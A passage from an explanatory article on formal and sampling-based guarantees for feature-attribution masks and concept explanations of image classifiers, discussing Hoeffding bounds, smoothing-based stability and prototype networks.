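One partial remedy is to report which pixels belong to every minimal mask. This takes one verifier query per pixel, with only that pixel free to vary. If the verifier finds a counterexample, every sufficient mask must include the pixel. If it proves that the decision holds, the rest of the image is a sufficient mask and contains a minimal mask without that pixel. At ε = 1, pixel 3 is the only pixel in the three-pixel image that belongs to every minimal mask. There are no such pixels for the network with 20 pairs, or in photographs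 where no single pixel can change the decision.

### Estimating how often a mask holds

A user who finds robust sufficiency too strict can ask how often a mask preserves the decision when the hidden pixels are random. Let p be the true probability and p̂ the share of N independent random fillings in which the decision survives. Each filling counts as 1 or 0, and for averages of such numbers Hoeffding's inequality gives

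Pr[|p̂ − p| ≥ t] ≤ 2·e^(−2Nt²)

where t is the error the user will tolerate. To keep the chance of a larger error below η, one sets the right-hand side to at most η and takes logarithms:

N ≥ ln(2/η) / (2t²)

For an error of 0.05 and 99% confidence, the method needs ln(200)/0.005 ≈ 1,060 runs of the classifier. If the decision stays the same in 1,007 of them, p̂ is 0.95 and the true probability is at least 0.90 with 99% confidence. As with the sample counts of Wäldchen and colleagues, the number of runs does not depend on the number of pixels, so the method works on any classifier that one can run about a thousand times.

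The confidence applies to a mask chosen before the sampling. Someone who tests 1,000 masks and reports one that passed should divide η by 1,000. This raises the number of fresh runs needed per mask to 2,442, a modest increase because η appears only inside a logarithm.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and adds one that needs fewer runs, for masks that never fail in the sample. If the true failure rate were above t, the chance of seeing no failure in N runs would be at most (1 − t)^N. Requiring this bound to be at most η gives N ≥ ln(η)/ln(1 − t). With t and η both at 0.01, 459 runs without a failure show with 99% confidence that the mask fails in at most 1% of cases.

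That is still far from proving that the mask never fails. Suppose 20 interchangeable pixels replace pixels 1 and 2 in the example, so the mask {3} fails only when all 20 are black. If each hidden pixel is black or white with equal probability, this happens about once in a million fillings. A run of 459 samples would almost certainly miss it, while a complete verifier would reject the mask. Whether the rare case matters depends on the use. An attacker would look for it, but ordinary variation in photographs might never produce it.

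### Stability when more of the image appears

Another kind of guarantee covers what happens when more of the original image is revealed. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, show a photograph that a vision transformer labels "goldfish". The model outputs the same label when it is given only the quarter of the image that SHAP ranks highest. Revealing one more patch of 28 by 28 pixels changes the label to "axolotl". The mask is sufficient when the hidden pixels are replaced with black, but few people would trust an explanation if revealing one more piece of the same photograph can change the label.

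Xue and colleagues call a mask stable if revealing any further patches leaves the decision unchanged. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is divided into 64 patches, so a mask of 16 patches has 2^48 larger masks to check. Xue and colleagues avoid checking them all by replacing the classifier h with a smoothed version, which averages h over random masks that keep each patch with probability q.

Smoothing limits how much any patch can matter. Take two masks that differ in one patch. After the random masking, the two images differ only if the random mask keeps that patch, which happens with probability q. The class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their averages can differ by at most q. Revealing r patches therefore changes each class probability by at most rq. The leading class can lose that much while its rival gains as much, so the decision is safe for up to

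r = (p_A − p_B) / (2q)

additional patches, where p_A and p_B are the two highest class probabilities on the masked image. With p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.05 and q = 1/4, r is 1.7, which guarantees stability for one extra patch. With the same probabilities and q = 1/8, it is 3.4, which covers three. The same formula, applied to the full photograph, limits how many patches outside the mask one can hide.

Computing the exact average over independent random masks would take 2^64 runs. But the argument above requires only that each patch stays visible with probability q, not that the patches are independent. Xue and colleagues therefore give each patch a fixed position on a circle and turn the whole circle by one random amount. A patch is visible if it lands within a marked arc that covers a fraction q of the circle. With 64 equally spaced turns there are only 64 masks, so the average can be computed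 exactly and the guarantee is proved without sampling error.

The tests used a vision transformer and ResNet50 with 2,000 ImageNet photographs, a scale far beyond what current complete verifiers can handle. But the guarantees cover few patches. Since p_A − p_B cannot exceed 1, r is at most 4 of the 64 patches at q = 1/8, and q must be 1/2 or less to cover even one patch. Attacks on 250 photographs suggest that the true limits are much higher, often up to half the image.

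Stronger smoothing also lowers accuracy, especially for ResNet50, which tolerated missing patches less well than the transformer. Both models had extra training on masked images. The most serious limitation is that the proof applies only to the smoothed classifier, which takes 64 runs to classify a single image. It guarantees nothing about the original classifier, which may be the one someone needs to explain.

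Jin and colleagues avoid this by applying the sampling formulas to the original classifier. Of all the ways to reveal up to r more patches, their stability rate is the share that preserve the decision made on the masked image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches, and kept the top 25% of patches. On the vision networks, masks from LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based ones, and all the methods beat random masks. The rates remained informative when r was too large for the smoothing guarantee to apply. Mild smoothing, with q at 0.5 or above, often raised the rate further with little loss of accuracy.

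A mask may have a high rate even if a single extra patch can overturn it, because the random samples rarely add so few patches. There are far more ways to add many patches than few, so with 147 hidden patches and r = 10, about 93% of the samples add exactly ten.

The definition also compares the label for each larger mask with the label of the masked image, which may differ from the original image's label. In the three-pixel example with black replacement, the classifier outputs "no" for the empty mask and for every single-pixel mask. The empty mask therefore has a stability rate of 100% at r = 1, although it does not preserve the original "yes". A user has to check baseline sufficiency separately.

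### Proofs over concepts instead of pixels

Some researchers think pixels are the wrong unit for explanations. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) argues that people can reason more easily with concepts, and bases the proof on a network's internal features instead. The method applies to prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with stored parts of training images, called prototypes. A prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any part of the image, and each class's score is a weighted sum of the activations.

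The simplest proof lists the most active prototypes. Every unlisted prototype must have an activation between the minimum possible value and the lowest listed value, which limits how much it can change the scores. Suppose that prototypes 1 and 2 each add their activation to class A, prototypes 3 and 4 add theirs to class B, and the four activations are 5, 4, 2 and 1. If the list contains only prototype 1, class A has at least 5, but class B could have up to 10. If the list contains prototypes 1 and 2, class A has 9 and class B has at most 8, which proves that the classifier chooses class A.

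This takes arithmetic instead of a solver. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) also uses the geometry of the feature space, because a known similarity to one prototype limits the possible similarity to others. It extends the method from ordinary distances to networks that measure similarity by angles or Gaussian densities.

The proof needs so little computation because it skips the part of the network that turns pixels into features. It shows that any image with the listed activations, and lower ones elsewhere, gets the same class, but it does not show which pixel changes would preserve those activations, or that a prototype of a bird's wing responds to what a person would call a wing.

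In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) instead work with ordinary classifiers, including ResNet18 and VGG19. They use the image-text model CLIP to find a direction in the feature space for each of 150 to 300 words, such as "harbour" or "forest". The method removes a concept by changing the features so that they no longer point in its direction. A set of concepts is sufficient if the decision stays the same when the method removes any or all of the others.

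Checking every combination would again take exponentially many runs. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring a concept never overturns the original decision, so a single run with all the other concepts removed is enough. The guarantee holds only if this assumption is true. They report experiments that support it, but the goldfish mask lacked this kind of stability.

Concept-level explanations share two problems with pixel masks. First, the result depends strongly on how a concept is removed, just as a pixel mask depends on the replacement rule. For cars that ResNet18 classified correctly, one search procedure found an average of 548 minimal sufficient sets per image with one removal method and 92 with another. Second, a single image can have many such sets. For satellite images of lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture, the average was more than 10,000 per image.

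Canizales and colleagues respond by looking for sets that recur across many images. In most of their cases, ten or fewer sets covered every image in a group. This is more useful to an engineer than a single arbitrary mask, but some of the recurring sets are hard to believe. For CLIP, "fairy" alone was among the leading explanations for satellite images of annual crops. The classifier may have learned a strange association, or the direction labelled "fairy" may represent something else. Knowing that the set is minimal does not help decide which explanation is right.

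### Evidence from people

The experiments described here don't test whether proved masks help people more than heuristic ones. Xue and colleagues and Jin and colleagues count how often a classifier's decision stays the same. Canizales and colleagues rate how plausible their explanations are, but they used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to sort the concepts into relevant and irrelevant ones. De Palma and colleagues claim that the pixels with counterexamples are easier to interpret, but they base this on their own reading of the images. A preference for small masks motivates much of the computation, but researchers typically assume this preference, as Bassan and colleagues note.

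To test this directly, researchers could show one group proved masks and another group heuristic masks of the same size, then ask both groups to predict how the classifier will respond to altered images. The alterations should include slight noise, covered objects and changed backgrounds, because a proof at ε = 0.01 gives reason to expect better predictions from the first group only on the noisy images.
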